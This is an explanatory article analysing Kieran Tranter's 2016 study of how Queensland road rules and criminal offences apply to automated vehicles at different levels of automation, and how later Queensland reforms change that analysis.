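# Kieran Tranter on automated vehicles and Queensland's road and criminal law

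## What did Tranter's article set out to examine?

An automated vehicle is a vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the driving. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a modest case. A car that completes a whole trip with nobody at the wheel is the extreme one. Traffic law grew up around a human driver, someone the state can license, breath-test, fine or imprison. In June 2016 the Australian legal scholar Kieran Tranter, in *The Challenges of Autonomous Motor Vehicles for Queensland Road and Criminal Laws*, worked through the law of one state to find out where it stops making sense once a computer takes over. (He wrote "autonomous vehicle" where later Australian reform papers write "automated vehicle".)

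Tranter concludes that most of Queensland's road and criminal law can adapt to automated vehicles, even though it rests on the idea of a responsible human, which automation undermines. In his view, a few anomalies need amendment soon, and larger changes can wait until fully self-driving vehicles are common. However, he uses "adaptable" broadly, to cover both provisions that already work as written and those that work only if courts read them leniently. For instance, he thinks a driver may use today's partial automation in Queensland provided nobody interprets the rules on proper control and due care too strictly.

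Tranter was then an associate professor at Griffith Law School, where he had taught since 2003. He moved to Queensland University of Technology in 2019 and now holds its chair of Law, Technology and Future, according to the university's *Professor Kieran Tranter*. Much of his writing concerns science fiction and popular culture as sources of ideas about law. The 2016 article is more practical, as is a 2025 article on automated vehicles and police stopping powers that he wrote with two co-authors.

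Tranter presented his article as a direct response to a recommendation by the National Transport Commission (NTC), the advisory body that proposes national land transport reforms to Australia's transport ministers. In December 2013 the NTC published a policy paper on cooperative intelligent transport systems, which let vehicles exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. The NTC was concerned that without a suitable legal framework Australia would miss the technology's benefits or fail to manage its risks. The paper's seventh recommendation called for Australian research on the law and policy of increasingly automated vehicles.

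Tranter attributes the expected benefits of automated vehicles to their proponents. Road crashes killed 1,300 people in Australia in 2012, 280 of them in Queensland, and the Australian Transport Council put the social cost of crashes at $27 billion a year. In New South Wales in 2011, driver factors such as inattention or alcohol played a part in 7,725 crashes, and mechanical factors in only 886. These figures show how much human error automation could remove, but not whether computers would add errors of their own, and several of Tranter's hardest legal questions begin with a malfunction. He also quotes promises by Nissan and General Motors to deliver fully autonomous cars by 2020. Neither company did, but his legal argument doesn't depend on the dates.

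### Three bodies of law and three phrases

Queensland spreads the relevant law over several instruments. The Transport Operations (Road Use Management) Act 1995 (Road Use Management Act) contains the offences of unlicensed driving, careless driving and drink driving. Of the two regulations under it, one deals with driver licensing, and the other, the Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009 (Queensland Road Rules), covers speed limits, stop signs, intersections and other road rules. The most serious cases fall under the Criminal Code 1899, where section 328A contains the offence of dangerous driving.

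When Tranter wrote, the maximum penalties rose steeply with the seriousness of the offence. Failing to stop at a stop sign carried 20 penalty units, the unit in which Queensland law sets fines. Driving under the influence carried 28 penalty units or nine months in prison. Dangerous driving that killed someone carried ten years, or fourteen with an aggravating factor such as intoxication. Tranter admits that the line between "road law" and "criminal law" is somewhat artificial, since breaking a road rule is also an offence. He separates them partly so that readers in other states can use his analysis of the road rules on its own.

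What he looks for in each body of law is the phrase that ties a human being to a vehicle:

- The Queensland Road Rules bind a driver, and they define driving to include being "in control of" the vehicle.
- Section 79 of the Road Use Management Act applies to an intoxicated person who drives a vehicle, tries to put it in motion, or is "in charge of" it, which is the broadest of the three links.
- Section 328A of the Criminal Code applies to a "person who operates" a vehicle dangerously.

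In an ordinary car these differences seldom matter, because the person behind the wheel satisfies all three phrases. In an automated car, a person may satisfy only some of them. Someone who tells a self-driving car to take them home never touches the steering or the brake, but they started the trip and are the only person aboard. On Tranter's reading, that person is probably not in control of the car, is probably in charge of it, and may or may not be operating it.

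He also considers whether the Criminal Code covers the remote hijacking of a vehicle. It seems to him that it does, through the offences of computer hacking, unlawful use of a motor vehicle, deprivation of liberty and kidnapping taken together. The hard part would be finding the hacker and proving the hack.

### The levels of automation

Who is in control depends on how much the computer does, so Tranter used a five-level scale published in 2013 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator. The levels differ in how far the human remains responsible for steering, accelerating and braking. Tranter gathers them into three groups. Later Australian reform papers use the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, so the last column of the table gives the nearest SAE level.

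| NHTSA level | Who does what | Everyday example | Tranter's group | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the vehicle at most gives warnings | A hazard alert on the dashboard | Minimal | 0 |
| 1 | The vehicle handles a single control function | Cruise control | Minimal | 1 |
| 2 | The vehicle handles two or more functions together; the human watches the road | Adaptive cruise control combined with lane keeping | Cooperative | 2 |
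| 3 | The vehicle drives itself in certain conditions; the human may look away but must be able to take over after a transition period | A traffic-jam mode on a motorway | Cooperative | 3 |
| 4 | The vehicle drives the entire trip, with or without people aboard | A car that takes a sleeping passenger home | Full | 4 and 5 |

The two scales match only roughly. NHTSA counted electronic stability control as level 1, but a car with only that feature is at level 0 on the SAE scale, because the system intervenes only for a moment. The scales differ more at the top. A vehicle at SAE level 4 never needs a human to take over but works only within set limits, such as one city or fair weather, while a vehicle at SAE level 5 can go wherever a human could drive. A driverless taxi that serves a single city is clearly at SAE level 4. It fits the NHTSA scale badly, because it needs no driver (like level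 4) but runs only in specific conditions (like level 3). NHTSA adopted the SAE scale in September 2016, three months after Tranter's article appeared.

Tranter's middle group, "cooperative" automation, includes both level 2 and level 3, although the difference between them matters a good deal in law. A level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time, while a level 3 driver may be answering email, so it is much easier to describe the level 2 driver as being in control of the vehicle. Tranter has to separate the two levels again when he turns to particular rules.

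### Why one state, and how far the findings carry

Tranter preferred a close study of Queensland's law to a cursory look at every state's. Although each Australian state makes its own traffic law, he justifies this choice by pointing to the Australian Road Rules, a model text that the NTC maintains and that Queensland has followed since 1999. Most jurisdictions enact the model directly. Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, Tasmania, South Australia and the Commonwealth share the wording and even the numbering of the rules, and the two mainland territories adopt the model by reference. Only Western Australia has a code that does not directly follow it. A problem in Brisbane with rule 297, which requires a driver to have proper control of the vehicle, is therefore also a problem in Sydney and Melbourne.

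Tranter makes the same claim for traffic-related criminal offences, which he says two decades of harmonisation have also brought into line. This goes too far, because his detailed evidence of uniformity concerns the road rules. Queensland's dangerous driving offence applies to *operating* a vehicle, whereas the nearest offences in New South Wales (section 52A of the Crimes Act 1900) and Victoria (section 319 of the Crimes Act 1958) apply to *driving* one, so his argument about the reach of "operates" does not transfer. The excuses an accused person might rely on come from Queensland's own Code. Tranter notes that Queensland uses common law principles to decide when a company has committed a crime, while the Commonwealth has a broader statutory scheme. The drink-driving offences are also in a state Act, outside the model rules. A lawyer in Sydney could use nearly all of his analysis of the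 road rules but would have to redo much of the rest.

### The method, and Tranter's own doubts about it

Tranter imagines a vehicle at each level of automation, applies the existing provisions to it to see who, if anyone, would be liable, and proposes an amendment where the result is absurd or uncertain. For the road rules, he starts with an automated vehicle that has broken a rule and asks whether the person inside would get the ticket. His amendments draw mainly on definitions that American states had already enacted.

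Tranter calls the first step, modelling how an emerging technology will turn out, "a common approach". His footnote there cites his own 2011 article, "The Law and Technology Enterprise: Uncovering the Template to Legal Scholarship on Technology", so he knew he was following a template. He had also spent years criticising this general kind of scholarship. Tranter (2007) argued that most legal writing on technology reduces law to a form of technical apparatus. Another 2011 paper, "The Laws of Technology and the Technology of Law", criticises the habit of finding a gap between existing law and a new machine and working out rules to fill it. According to the summary in Blay's *An overview of theories about regulation of technology* (2015), this habit crowds out the longer history of technology, the cultural and social forces that stand between law and machines, and the possibility that law is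 itself a kind of technology. The abstract of a third 2011 piece, "The Speculative Jurisdiction", reproduced in the blog post *Science fiction as spur to law* (2012), describes legal scholarship on technology as "thoroughly speculative" and science fiction as the source of its images.

Much of this applies to the 2016 article. Tranter relies on manufacturers' promises about the future, looks for a "lacuna" in the rules, and says little about how police use their discretion or how people behave in cars. He departs from the pattern, though, in finding the gap fairly small. He also returns to the older theme of law as technology in one passage, where he expects manufacturers to program the road rules into level 4 vehicles, so that the rules become software rather than instructions to people.

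A year later, in *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law*, Tranter (2017) complained that lawyers who write about "disruption" predict sweeping change but still assume that the forms of modern law will endure. This criticism partly applies to his own earlier article. He pictures a mature network of level 4 vehicles that needs no traffic lights, stop signs or lane markings, yet he recommends only a wider definition of "driver". He intends that definition for the years of transition and expects other reforms to follow, so the tension is mild.

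These criticisms don't make the audit wrong. Deciding whether the word "person" in a regulation can include a car requires close reading, and a magistrate with a disputed ticket would have to do it in much the way Tranter does. The audit is weak at prediction, because statutory text cannot settle whether police would charge a drunk passenger asleep in a self-driving car, or how long the public would tolerate such charges. On these points Tranter relies on "community acceptance", which he doesn't investigate.

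### What the article leaves out

Tranter deliberately leaves out privacy and civil liability, meaning who pays for injuries, damaged property and defective products. Both are among five sets of legal issues he listed in a short piece for Griffith University's news site. In that piece, he wondered whether drivers who were not at fault would still be liable under existing insurance arrangements, or whether manufacturers would be liable under consumer law, and said he was "uncertain as to the solution". He noted that some cars already made the driver press a button accepting liability before using features such as automatic braking. On privacy, he thought connected vehicles would need national standards on what data they record and who may see it.

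Civil liability is harder than privacy to separate from the question of who broke a road rule. If manufacturers have to pay for crashes, they have a strong reason to build vehicles that obey the rules, whoever gets the ticket, and the case for holding the occupant responsible becomes weaker. Near the end of the 2016 article, Tranter writes that the biggest issue as automation increases will be how to balance civil and criminal liability between the people who own or ride in these vehicles and the companies that make them. He leaves that issue for another paper.

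## Who is the driver when the vehicle drives itself?

Most of the Queensland Road Rules are instructions to a driver, so a ticket can be issued only if there is a driver to receive it. Three definitions determine who that is. Under rule 16, a driver is the person who is driving a vehicle. The dictionary at the end of the regulation adds that to drive "includes be in control of". The road rules don't define "person", so Tranter turns to the Acts Interpretation Act 1954, which supplies default meanings for Queensland legislation. Under that Act, a person includes an individual and a corporation, and an individual is a natural person.

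The three road rules at the centre of Tranter's argument (16, 128 and 297) still apply to car drivers as they did in 2016, according to the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009). The 2022 amendments to rule 16 concern riders. Only the mobile phone rule has changed much.

Whether someone is driving is a question of fact. The leading Australian authority is the Victorian case *Tink v Francis* (1983), which courts in several states have relied on. Chief Justice Young thought the answer would often depend on how far the person was relying on the driver's controls. He said that driving a car, in the ordinary meaning of the word, involves "some control of the propulsive force" that makes it move. Tranter draws from this a practical test of who is responsible for the steering, the accelerator and the brake.

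At NHTSA level 4 the computer handles all three, so the occupant is only a passenger. The vehicle controls itself, but it can't be a driver because it isn't a person. Tranter concludes that if the vehicle runs a stop sign, neither it nor the occupant gets a ticket. He also finds no general provision that limits Queensland's roads to vehicles with drivers. The vehicle may therefore use the roads without being subject to the rules, which he calls untenable.

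A prosecutor might rely on the word "some" in *Tink v Francis*, because a passenger who picks the destination and can press a stop button has a little control over whether the car moves. But a taxi passenger has about as much control, and nobody considers them the driver.

Tranter says very few rules would still apply to the occupant, mainly those on seatbelts and on riding in parts of the vehicle not designed for passengers. Even the seatbelt rules partly depend on a driver. The Queensland Government's *Transport Legislation (Distracted Driver and Other Matters) Amendment Regulation 2021* makes the driver responsible for ensuring that a child under 16 is properly restrained. If two parents ride in a level 4 car with an unbuckled toddler, neither parent breaches this duty.

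In practice, the registered owner would still receive some of the tickets. When a camera detects an offence, the notice goes to the owner, who has 28 days to name the actual driver in a statutory declaration, according to the Queensland Law Handbook's *Traffic Offences* (2026). An owner whose car drove itself would have nobody to name and might have to argue Tranter's point before a magistrate.

### Could a company be the driver?

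Tranter answers "neither" because he assumes that "person" in the road rules means a human. He infers this from the Acts Interpretation Act's circular definition of an individual. But the same Act expressly includes corporations in its definition of "person". Tranter also accepts, when discussing the dangerous driving offence, that a manufacturer might be the "person who operates" a vehicle, so perhaps a company could also be the driver under the road rules.

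Rule 348 gives this idea some support. Where the context permits, a reference to a driver doing something means the driver *causing* the driver's vehicle to do it, and a manufacturer whose software turns the wheel has arguably caused the car to turn. But the dictionary defines "driver's vehicle" as the vehicle the driver is driving, so the rule helps only once there is a driver. Engineers who finished the code a year earlier weren't using the driver's controls in the sense of *Tink v Francis*.

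Tranter doesn't discuss section 57A of the Road Use Management Act, which covers corporate responsibility. Under that section, an act done for a company by an executive officer, employee or agent counts as the company's act, unless the company took all reasonable steps to prevent it or was in no position to influence it. This suits a delivery firm whose employee speeds, and might also suit a company whose employee steers a car remotely. But software is not an officer or employee, and an agent is ordinarily a person.

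Licensing law makes it even odder to treat a company as the driver. Section 78 of the Road Use Management Act makes it an offence for a person to drive on a road without a driver licence, and companies can't get one. A manufacturer that counted as the driver would break the law on every trip. So Tranter's answer of "neither" is probably right, but he needed to address companies to establish it.

### The blocked intersection

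Tranter's main example for level 3 is a car in congested traffic. The driver has switched on a traffic-jam mode and, as the system allows, turned to something else while the car follows the vehicle in front. When that vehicle brakes suddenly, the automated car stops behind it and is stuck in a blocked intersection.

Rule 128 prohibits drivers from entering an intersection they can't drive through because it, or the road beyond it, is blocked. The maximum fine is 20 penalty units. In Tranter's analysis, the system, rather than the human, decided to enter the intersection and was in control of the car, but the system isn't a person, so rule 128 applies to nobody.

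The facts don't quite fit the rule, because the offence is entering the intersection, not stopping in it. If the way was clear when the car went in, a human driver faced with the same sudden braking would also have a good answer to the charge. A better example is a car that follows the queue into an intersection when the road beyond is already full. A human driver who did that would plainly breach rule 128. The same difficulty arises under rule 128A, which requires drivers to keep out of blocked pedestrian and bicycle crossings.

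Whether the human has stopped driving is also less clear than Tranter suggests. He accepts that a level 3 car still has a "driver" in the ordinary sense, someone in the driver's seat who can take over. The definition of "drive" only *includes* being in control, so it allows for other ways of driving. A court could decide that a person who switched on the mode and can brake at any moment keeps some control of the propulsive force. Tranter instead considers each decision separately, so that whoever chose to enter the intersection was driving at that moment. *Tink v Francis* doesn't require this. Fairness does support his approach, since a level 3 system lets the human look away, and it would be harsh to fine them for something they had no duty to watch. The gap at level 3 is likely, but a magistrate could avoid it.

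### Proper control and due care

Switching on the automation might itself be an offence. Rule 297(1) prohibits driving without "proper control" of the vehicle. Section 83 of the Road Use Management Act makes it an offence to drive without due care and attention, with a maximum penalty in 2016 of 40 penalty units or six months in prison. Someone who takes their hands off the wheel at level 2, or reads a book at level 3, might fall short of both standards. Tranter's approval of partial automation therefore depends on a lenient reading of them.

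There is very little authority on what proper control means. Tranter cites *Mylrea v Nye* (1996), in which Justice Demack treated driving into an area with no visibility as a failure of proper control. Tranter points out that the remark was about civil liability, not rule 297. The case also predates Queensland's adoption of the model road rules by three years. Because the remark concerned a driver who couldn't see where he was going, it is a poor guide to whether a driver who can see but lets the car steer has proper control.

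At level 3, this problem and the blocked intersection can't arise at the same moment. Rule 297 and section 83 apply only to someone who is driving, so a human who stops being the driver once the system takes over can't be driving without proper control. If the human is still the driver, rule 128 applies to them. Tranter can hold both positions only by placing the breach of rule 297 at the moment when the human switches the system on, but the driver has full control until then.

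The risk is more real at level 2, where the human is the driver throughout. Even there, I expect liability under section 83 to depend on what care was "due" in the circumstances. A driver who watches the road while the car keeps its lane has a decent argument that they took due care, but one who falls asleep has none.

### Licences, screens and phones

Tranter bases his view of licensing on his reading of "driver". Occupants of a level 4 car don't drive, so they don't need a licence, and neither does the car, because it isn't a person. At level 2 the human clearly needs one. At level 3 Tranter would require a licence whenever the human might have to take over during the trip. That is sensible policy, but section 78 penalises driving, not being available to drive. If the system handled a whole trip without handing back control, an unlicensed person in the driver's seat could use Tranter's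 argument about the blocked intersection.

The distraction rules are weak in a different way, because they regulate devices rather than attention. Rule 299 prohibits driving with a working television or display screen visible from the driver's position, but exempts a "driver's aid", including navigation and "intelligent highway and vehicle system equipment". A dashboard full of traffic alerts is therefore lawful, however distracting it is. Queensland last amended this rule in 2014.

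Only rule 300, on phones, has changed since Tranter wrote. At that time it covered only a phone in the driver's hand. He predicted that a rule tied to one device would become obsolete, since it missed tablets and smart watches. The Queensland Government's *Explanatory notes for SL 2019 No. 240* (2019) still describe the rule in terms of a hand-held phone. Since 26 July 2021, "use" has also covered resting a phone on any part of the body, even if it is switched off. A later amendment extended the rule to phones that can't make calls. CarExpert's *Major loophole with Queensland mobile phone laws closed* reported that drivers had been escaping a $1,078 fine and four demerit points on the ground that their phones couldn't make calls. Rule 300 is still about phones, so Tranter's criticism that it misses tablets and smart watches still holds.

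The wider rule makes a level 3 driver's position more awkward. Someone who answers email on a hand-held phone while the car drives itself commits an offence only if they are still the driver. The 2021 regulation also approved roadside cameras that photograph the cabin. Each image includes details such as the time, lane and direction of travel, but not whether a computer was driving.

### Road rules as software

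If manufacturers program the road rules into level 4 cars, as Tranter expects, some rules will convert easily. Rule 144A requires a motor vehicle to pass a cyclist with at least 1 metre to spare where the speed limit is 60 km/h or less, and 1.5 metres where it is higher. Other rules depend on judgement, such as rule 139, which lets a driver cross the centre of the road to avoid an obstruction if this is "necessary and reasonable, in all the circumstances". An engineer has to decide beforehand, for every car in the fleet, what a magistrate can decide after the event. The software would also have to recognise a gesture under rule 303A, which requires a driver to pull over, stop the engine and wait if a person in charge of a restive horse raises a hand and points to the animal.

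His bolder prediction is a fully automated network without lights or signs, where vehicles would communicate constantly and determine priority from their speed, direction and destination. Tranter doesn't apply this to the transition, when automated cars would share the road with human drivers and need to behave predictably. He says little more about mixed traffic, even though *Regulation of Road Behaviour* (2018), a theoretical article in the *Sydney Law Review*, refers readers to him on that subject instead of covering it.

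Pedestrians and cyclists are a bigger obstacle to the prediction, because they would remain after the last human-driven car had gone. People on foot need traffic to stop, whether at a light, at a marked crossing or under a duty to give way. Because they aren't connected to the vehicles' network, they need public rules they can understand. Tranter's prediction could hold on a motorway closed to pedestrians and cyclists, but it is hard to see it holding on a suburban street. Queensland has meanwhile been adding rules for small vehicles under human control. Amendments in 2026 added speed limits for electrically power-assisted cycles, including 12 km/h on footpaths with no posted limit.

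### Stopping a car that has no driver

Tranter returned to the problem of vehicles without a driver in "Automated vehicles, the 'driver dilemma', stopping powers, and paradigms of regulating road traffic", a 2025 article on police stopping powers written with Mark Brady of Charles Darwin University and Belinda Bennett and published in *Computer Law & Security Review*. According to Charles Darwin University's *But officer, I wasn't driving!*, the article examines Australian legislation on stopping vehicles and finds that most of the powers are directed at a human driver. In South Australia, for example, an authorised officer may direct a driver to stop a vehicle or not to move it, but has nobody to direct if the vehicle has no driver.

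The article's conclusion about existing law is broader than Tranter's in 2016. In a passage quoted by Dudley-Nicholson in *Aussie road rules are not ready for self-driving cars*, the article concludes that there is legally no driver whenever an automated driving system (ADS) is operating. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, so the conclusion covers a traffic-jam mode as well as a driverless taxi.

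Brady and his co-authors look to passenger transport law for a remedy. In New South Wales, officers can stop a taxi or hire car regardless of who is driving it, because the power attaches to the vehicle. Brady argues that other road traffic laws should follow this template. He also responds to the suggestion, which Tranter himself made in 2016, that an automated future won't need the familiar rules of the road. Brady says roadside enforcement would still need powers to stop vehicles in that future.

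The template would give an officer clear authority to stop a driverless car without having to decide who the driver is. It doesn't settle who commits an offence if the car fails to stop when signalled. Regulators can normally pursue the business that operates a taxi, but a privately owned car may contain only a sleeping passenger.

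## Can an occupant be guilty of drink driving or dangerous driving?

Most of the road rules don't apply to an occupant who isn't the driver, but the occupant may still be guilty of drink driving. Section 79 of the Road Use Management Act covers an intoxicated person who drives a vehicle, attempts to put one in motion or is in charge of one. This is the same whether the prosecution relies on a blood alcohol reading, a drug test or other evidence that the person was under the influence. Tranter gives "drive" the meaning it has in the road rules. An attempt to put a vehicle in motion covers failed efforts to drive, such as trying to start a car with the wrong key.

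"In charge of" is much broader. In *Hayes v Wilson* (1984), Chief Justice Campbell described the person in charge of a vehicle as the one "with the capacity of driving it or putting it in motion". On that definition, a drunk person can commit the offence without moving the vehicle. Under section 124(1)(t) of the same Act, a person is presumed to be in charge of a vehicle if they behave like its driver, or like someone with "possession, custody, care, or management" of it. The accused can rebut this presumption with evidence.

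Section 79(6), the "sleeping it off" exception, protects a person who is outside the driver's seat of a safely parked vehicle and is sober enough to show that they don't intend to drive. The exception follows a 1976 recommendation by the federal Law Reform Commission, which wanted to narrow what "in charge of" had come to cover.

### Drunk and alone in a level 4 car

Tranter thinks a drunk woman clearly commits an offence if she leaves a pub, gets into the back of her own NHTSA level 4 car and tells it to take her home. She has put the car in motion by engaging the automation, and because she is alone she appears to have the care of it. The exception that would let her sleep it off in the back seat outside the pub doesn't apply once the car is moving.

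Tranter considers this an anomaly because a drunk passenger commits no offence when a sober person is driving, and in the level 4 car the computer drives instead. He expected pressure to relax section 79 as people came to trust the technology, and the NTC later proposed exemptions.

The strength of the comparison depends on the car's design. If the car still has a steering wheel and pedals, the woman can climb into the front and take over, which is much harder when a sober friend is in the driver's seat. Parliament has good reason to worry about drunk people in that position. If the car has no manual controls, that danger disappears and the anomaly is as stark as Tranter says. Under *Hayes v Wilson*, this difference does not matter, because the capacity to put the vehicle in motion is enough.

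She might argue that she had handed responsibility to someone else. In *Kunze v Vowles* (1955), the Queensland Supreme Court treated being in charge of a vehicle as partly a matter of responsibility, and a drunk person can stop being in charge by handing it to another person. Tranter mentions this rule but doesn't apply it to a level 4 car.

The argument probably fails for a private owner. The car isn't a person, so on Tranter's own reasoning about drivers it seems unable to take on legal responsibility. The manufacturer is a legal person, but it didn't agree to look after this trip as a sober friend would. Rebutting the presumption in section 124(1)(t) wouldn't be enough either, because the prosecution could still prove directly that the owner was able to set the car moving.

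A passenger in a driverless taxi has a better case. The company owns the car, maintains it and may have staff who can stop it remotely, so the passenger was never responsible for it. Pressing a button to start the ride is like telling a cab driver to go. Section 79 might therefore treat two equally drunk people in identical cars differently because one of them owns the car.

Tranter thinks the existing law is right for levels 2 and 3. The human may have to supervise the system or take over from it, and must be sober to do either.

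The Queensland Parliament's *Transport and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, as introduced, would amend section 79 without addressing automation. It leaves the three links unchanged and keeps the sleeping-it-off exception. From 1 December 2026, it would raise the maximum fine for driving under the influence to 40 penalty units, up from 28 when Tranter wrote. It would also set a minimum of 10 penalty units where the court imposes only a fine. A magistrate who thought it absurd to punish the woman in the back seat would then have less room to impose a token fine.

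### What section 328A covers

Dangerous driving is a far more serious charge. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the accused meant to drive dangerously. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, courts judge the driving objectively, against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. Parliament has increased the penalties since Tranter wrote. The Queensland Government's *Miles Doing What Matters* (2024) announced that the maximum for causing death or grievous bodily harm would rise from 10 to 14 years in prison, and would be 20 years for drivers who also evaded police or left the scene.

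Tranter quotes section 328A as applying to a person who "operates … a vehicle dangerously", but the words he omits cover a second way of committing the offence. Driving Law's *Essential Guide to Dangerous Driving* gives the full wording, which also applies to anyone who dangerously interferes "in any way" with a vehicle's operation. Queensland Courts' *Dangerous Operation of a Motor Vehicle*, a guide for trial judges, lists operating and interfering as alternatives for both the basic offence and the offence of causing death or grievous bodily harm.

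Tranter's main authority on "operates" is the Queensland Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Covington* (2003), but the missing words undermine his use of it. In May 2002 six friends were travelling in two vehicles on a highway near Ipswich. Covington, a passenger in the front vehicle, threw two or three plastic bottles at the car behind, which was doing more than 100 km/h. Its driver, Cooke, swerved, lost control and crashed, killing one of his passengers and seriously injuring another.

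Tranter infers that a passenger can "operate" a vehicle, but that operating extends no further than actively unsafe acts such as throwing a bottle. He acknowledges in a footnote that the appeal was only about the sentence and that nobody disputed whether Covington had operated a vehicle.

The jury in fact convicted Covington only of dangerous *interference* with a motor vehicle, so the case can't show how far "operates" extends. *R v Cooke* (2004), the other driver's appeal to the Queensland Court of Appeal, sets out the charges. The first two counts concerned dangerous operation of each vehicle. The third, an alternative to the second, charged Covington alone with dangerous interference. Tranter's mistake is understandable, because the *Covington* judgment loosely calls this third count "dangerous operation".

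### A malfunctioning car kills a pedestrian

Suppose a level 4 car fails to detect a pedestrian on a crossing and kills him while its owner reads in the back seat. Tranter thinks the owner probably didn't operate the car, because she did nothing comparable to throwing a bottle. Without *Covington*, that argument loses its support. He also offers the opposite reading, that in plain terms a person operates a level 4 car by getting in and starting a journey. It now looks stronger than he allowed. In ordinary English, someone who presses the button in a lift operates the lift, even though a computer controls the motor.

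Even on that reading, the prosecution would have to prove that the owner caused the death, a requirement Tranter doesn't discuss. She started the trip, but any careful owner would have done the same, and her lawyer would argue that the malfunction killed the pedestrian.

Tranter thinks she could also rely on either of two excuses in the Criminal Code. Section 23(1)(b) excuses a person for an event that they didn't intend or foresee as a possible consequence, and that an ordinary person wouldn't reasonably have foreseen. Section 24 excuses someone who acted on an honest and reasonable but mistaken belief, in this case that the car was working properly. Section 24 seems safer. News reports of self-driving crashes make it easier to foresee that such a car might fail, but an owner who has read them can still reasonably believe that her own car is sound.

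Section 23(1)(a), which Tranter doesn't consider, excuses acts that occur independently of a person's will. The owner didn't will the car to drive through the crossing, but if her act of operating was the instruction to start, she willed that. The excuse does come up in dangerous operation cases. In *R v Tramsek* (2025), the trial judge put section 23(1)(b) to the jury but declined to put section 23(1)(a). The Queensland Court of Appeal quashed the conviction for dangerous operation causing death and ordered a new trial.

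These excuses would fail if the owner knew that the car was defective. Tranter compares such an owner to Covington, but *R v Quinlan* (1994), which he cites in a footnote, is a better guide. There the Court of Appeal counted four bald tyres, along with speed and alcohol, towards a finding of dangerous operation. Tranter says he found few decisions in which a known defect was enough by itself. An owner who ignored repeated warnings about a failed sensor would still be at real risk of conviction, since the vehicle's condition is one of the circumstances courts must consider under section 328A.

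At level 3 the human has more to do, and Tranter identifies two ways to commit the offence:

- The human switches on the automation in conditions it can't handle, and the car becomes dangerous.
- The human fails to take over when the system disengages or starts to malfunction.

A person who switches on a motorway system in conditions its manual rules out is acting deliberately and has full control at that moment. Failing to take over after a warning is harder to prosecute because it is an omission. Since a level 3 system allows a transition period, a court would have to decide how quickly a competent and careful person would have responded. If the car crashed two seconds after the first warning, the human would have a good defence. At level 2, Tranter has no doubt that the human is operating the vehicle.

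### "Operates" becomes "drives" in March 2027

Much of this analysis will soon be out of date. Queensland's *Criminal Code (Dangerous Driving) and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2026* received assent on 21 September 2026, and its main parts commence on 1 March 2027. For offences committed from that date, the bill as introduced replaces section 328A with several separate offences. The main offence for cars will apply to a person who "drives a motor vehicle dangerously". The word "operates" will remain only for other vehicles, such as trains, boats and aircraft.

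The maximum penalty for driving a motor vehicle dangerously will be five years in prison, rising to 16 years if the driving causes death or grievous bodily harm, and to 25 in aggravated cases. A separate offence, with the same basic maximums, covers a person who interferes dangerously with the *driving* of a motor vehicle.

Attorney-General Frecklington (2026) says in the bill's *Statement of Compatibility* that the aims are clear, contemporary provisions and appropriate penalties. The Queensland Government (2026) promoted the change as a modern framework for motor vehicles and "emerging transport modes". The new chapter refers specifically to power-assisted cycles and personal mobility devices, but it doesn't mention automated vehicles or define "drives".

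Tranter's plain reading of "operates" might have covered the owner in the back seat, but "drives" probably won't, for the same reasons that a level 4 occupant falls outside the road rules. At level 3, the change to "drives" creates the same gap in the Criminal Code that Tranter found in the road rules. If a human stops driving once the system takes over, someone who ignores a request to resume control may not be driving when the car crashes. A court could avoid this result by holding that a person who has agreed to take over on request never stops driving. Parliament could have settled the point by defining "drives".

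### Could prosecutors convict the manufacturer?

Tranter suggests that if the occupant didn't operate the malfunctioning car, the manufacturer might have. He extends the idea to the hardware and software suppliers, and to the service centre that last updated the system. Queensland can convict companies of crimes, and the Penalties and Sentences Act 1992 has a formula for replacing a prison term with a fine.

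A company acts only through people, so the court has to decide whose acts count as the company's own. For offences under the Code, Queensland uses the common law test of the "directing mind and will", usually the board and the chief executive. Tranter says other employees' acts also count if they were following the directing mind's instructions. Engineers who design and program cars are doing what the board told them to do, so he concludes there is "an argument" for convicting the company if their work led to the malfunction.

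One step in the argument is weak, because it shows that the company built the car, while the offence is operating it. A manufacturer that sold a car three years ago has a much looser connection to today's trip than a taxi company that monitors its fleet. The board also didn't instruct anyone to write software that misses pedestrians. The prosecution doesn't have to prove intention, but the company could still argue that it honestly and reasonably believed the software was safe. Test results and earlier incident reports would then be crucial, particularly if they had reached the board.

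The move to "drives" in March 2027 makes a conviction harder still, because a company can't easily count as the driver of a car. The new chapter adds no rule for attributing dangerous driving to companies, so the common law test remains. Queensland created an offence of industrial manslaughter in 2017, which lets prosecutors charge a business whose negligence kills a worker, but it is part of workplace safety law and wasn't written for a defective car that kills a pedestrian.

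### Hacking and other interference

Tranter was more confident about hackers. He thought section 408E of the Code, on computer hacking, would cover anyone who got into a vehicle's software without permission, even if they did no harm. The maximum penalties in 2016 ranged from two to ten years in prison. A hacker who took control of the car would also commit unlawful use of a motor vehicle under section 408A, which carried a maximum of seven years. A hacker who trapped or carried off the occupant could be charged with deprivation of liberty under section 355 (maximum three years), or with kidnapping under section 354 (maximum seven years) if they meant to gain something by it.

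Tranter found it harder to identify an offence that fits a hacker who makes a car crash. The aggravated forms of section 408E seemed to him to cover financial loss but not physical injury. Section 319, on endangering the safe use of a vehicle, carries life imprisonment but requires an intent to injure or endanger someone, and he found a record of only one conviction. He thought it merely possible that a hacker could be the person "operating" the car under section 328A.

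The words Tranter left out solve most of this problem, so existing law covered dangerous interference better than he realised. Someone who corrupts a car's software so that it crashes plainly interferes with its operation, whether or not they also operate it. "In any way" is broad enough to include people who never touch the software, such as someone who shines a laser at the car's cameras.

From March 2027 the position is less clear. A hacker who steers and brakes a car remotely is probably driving it. The person with the laser isn't, and can be guilty only of interfering with "the driving" of a car that, in Tranter's view, nobody drives. A court would probably count the computer's activity as driving for this purpose, because otherwise people in driverless cars would be less protected than everyone else. But the court would then have to explain why the car is being driven when somebody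 interferes with it and has no driver when it hits a pedestrian.

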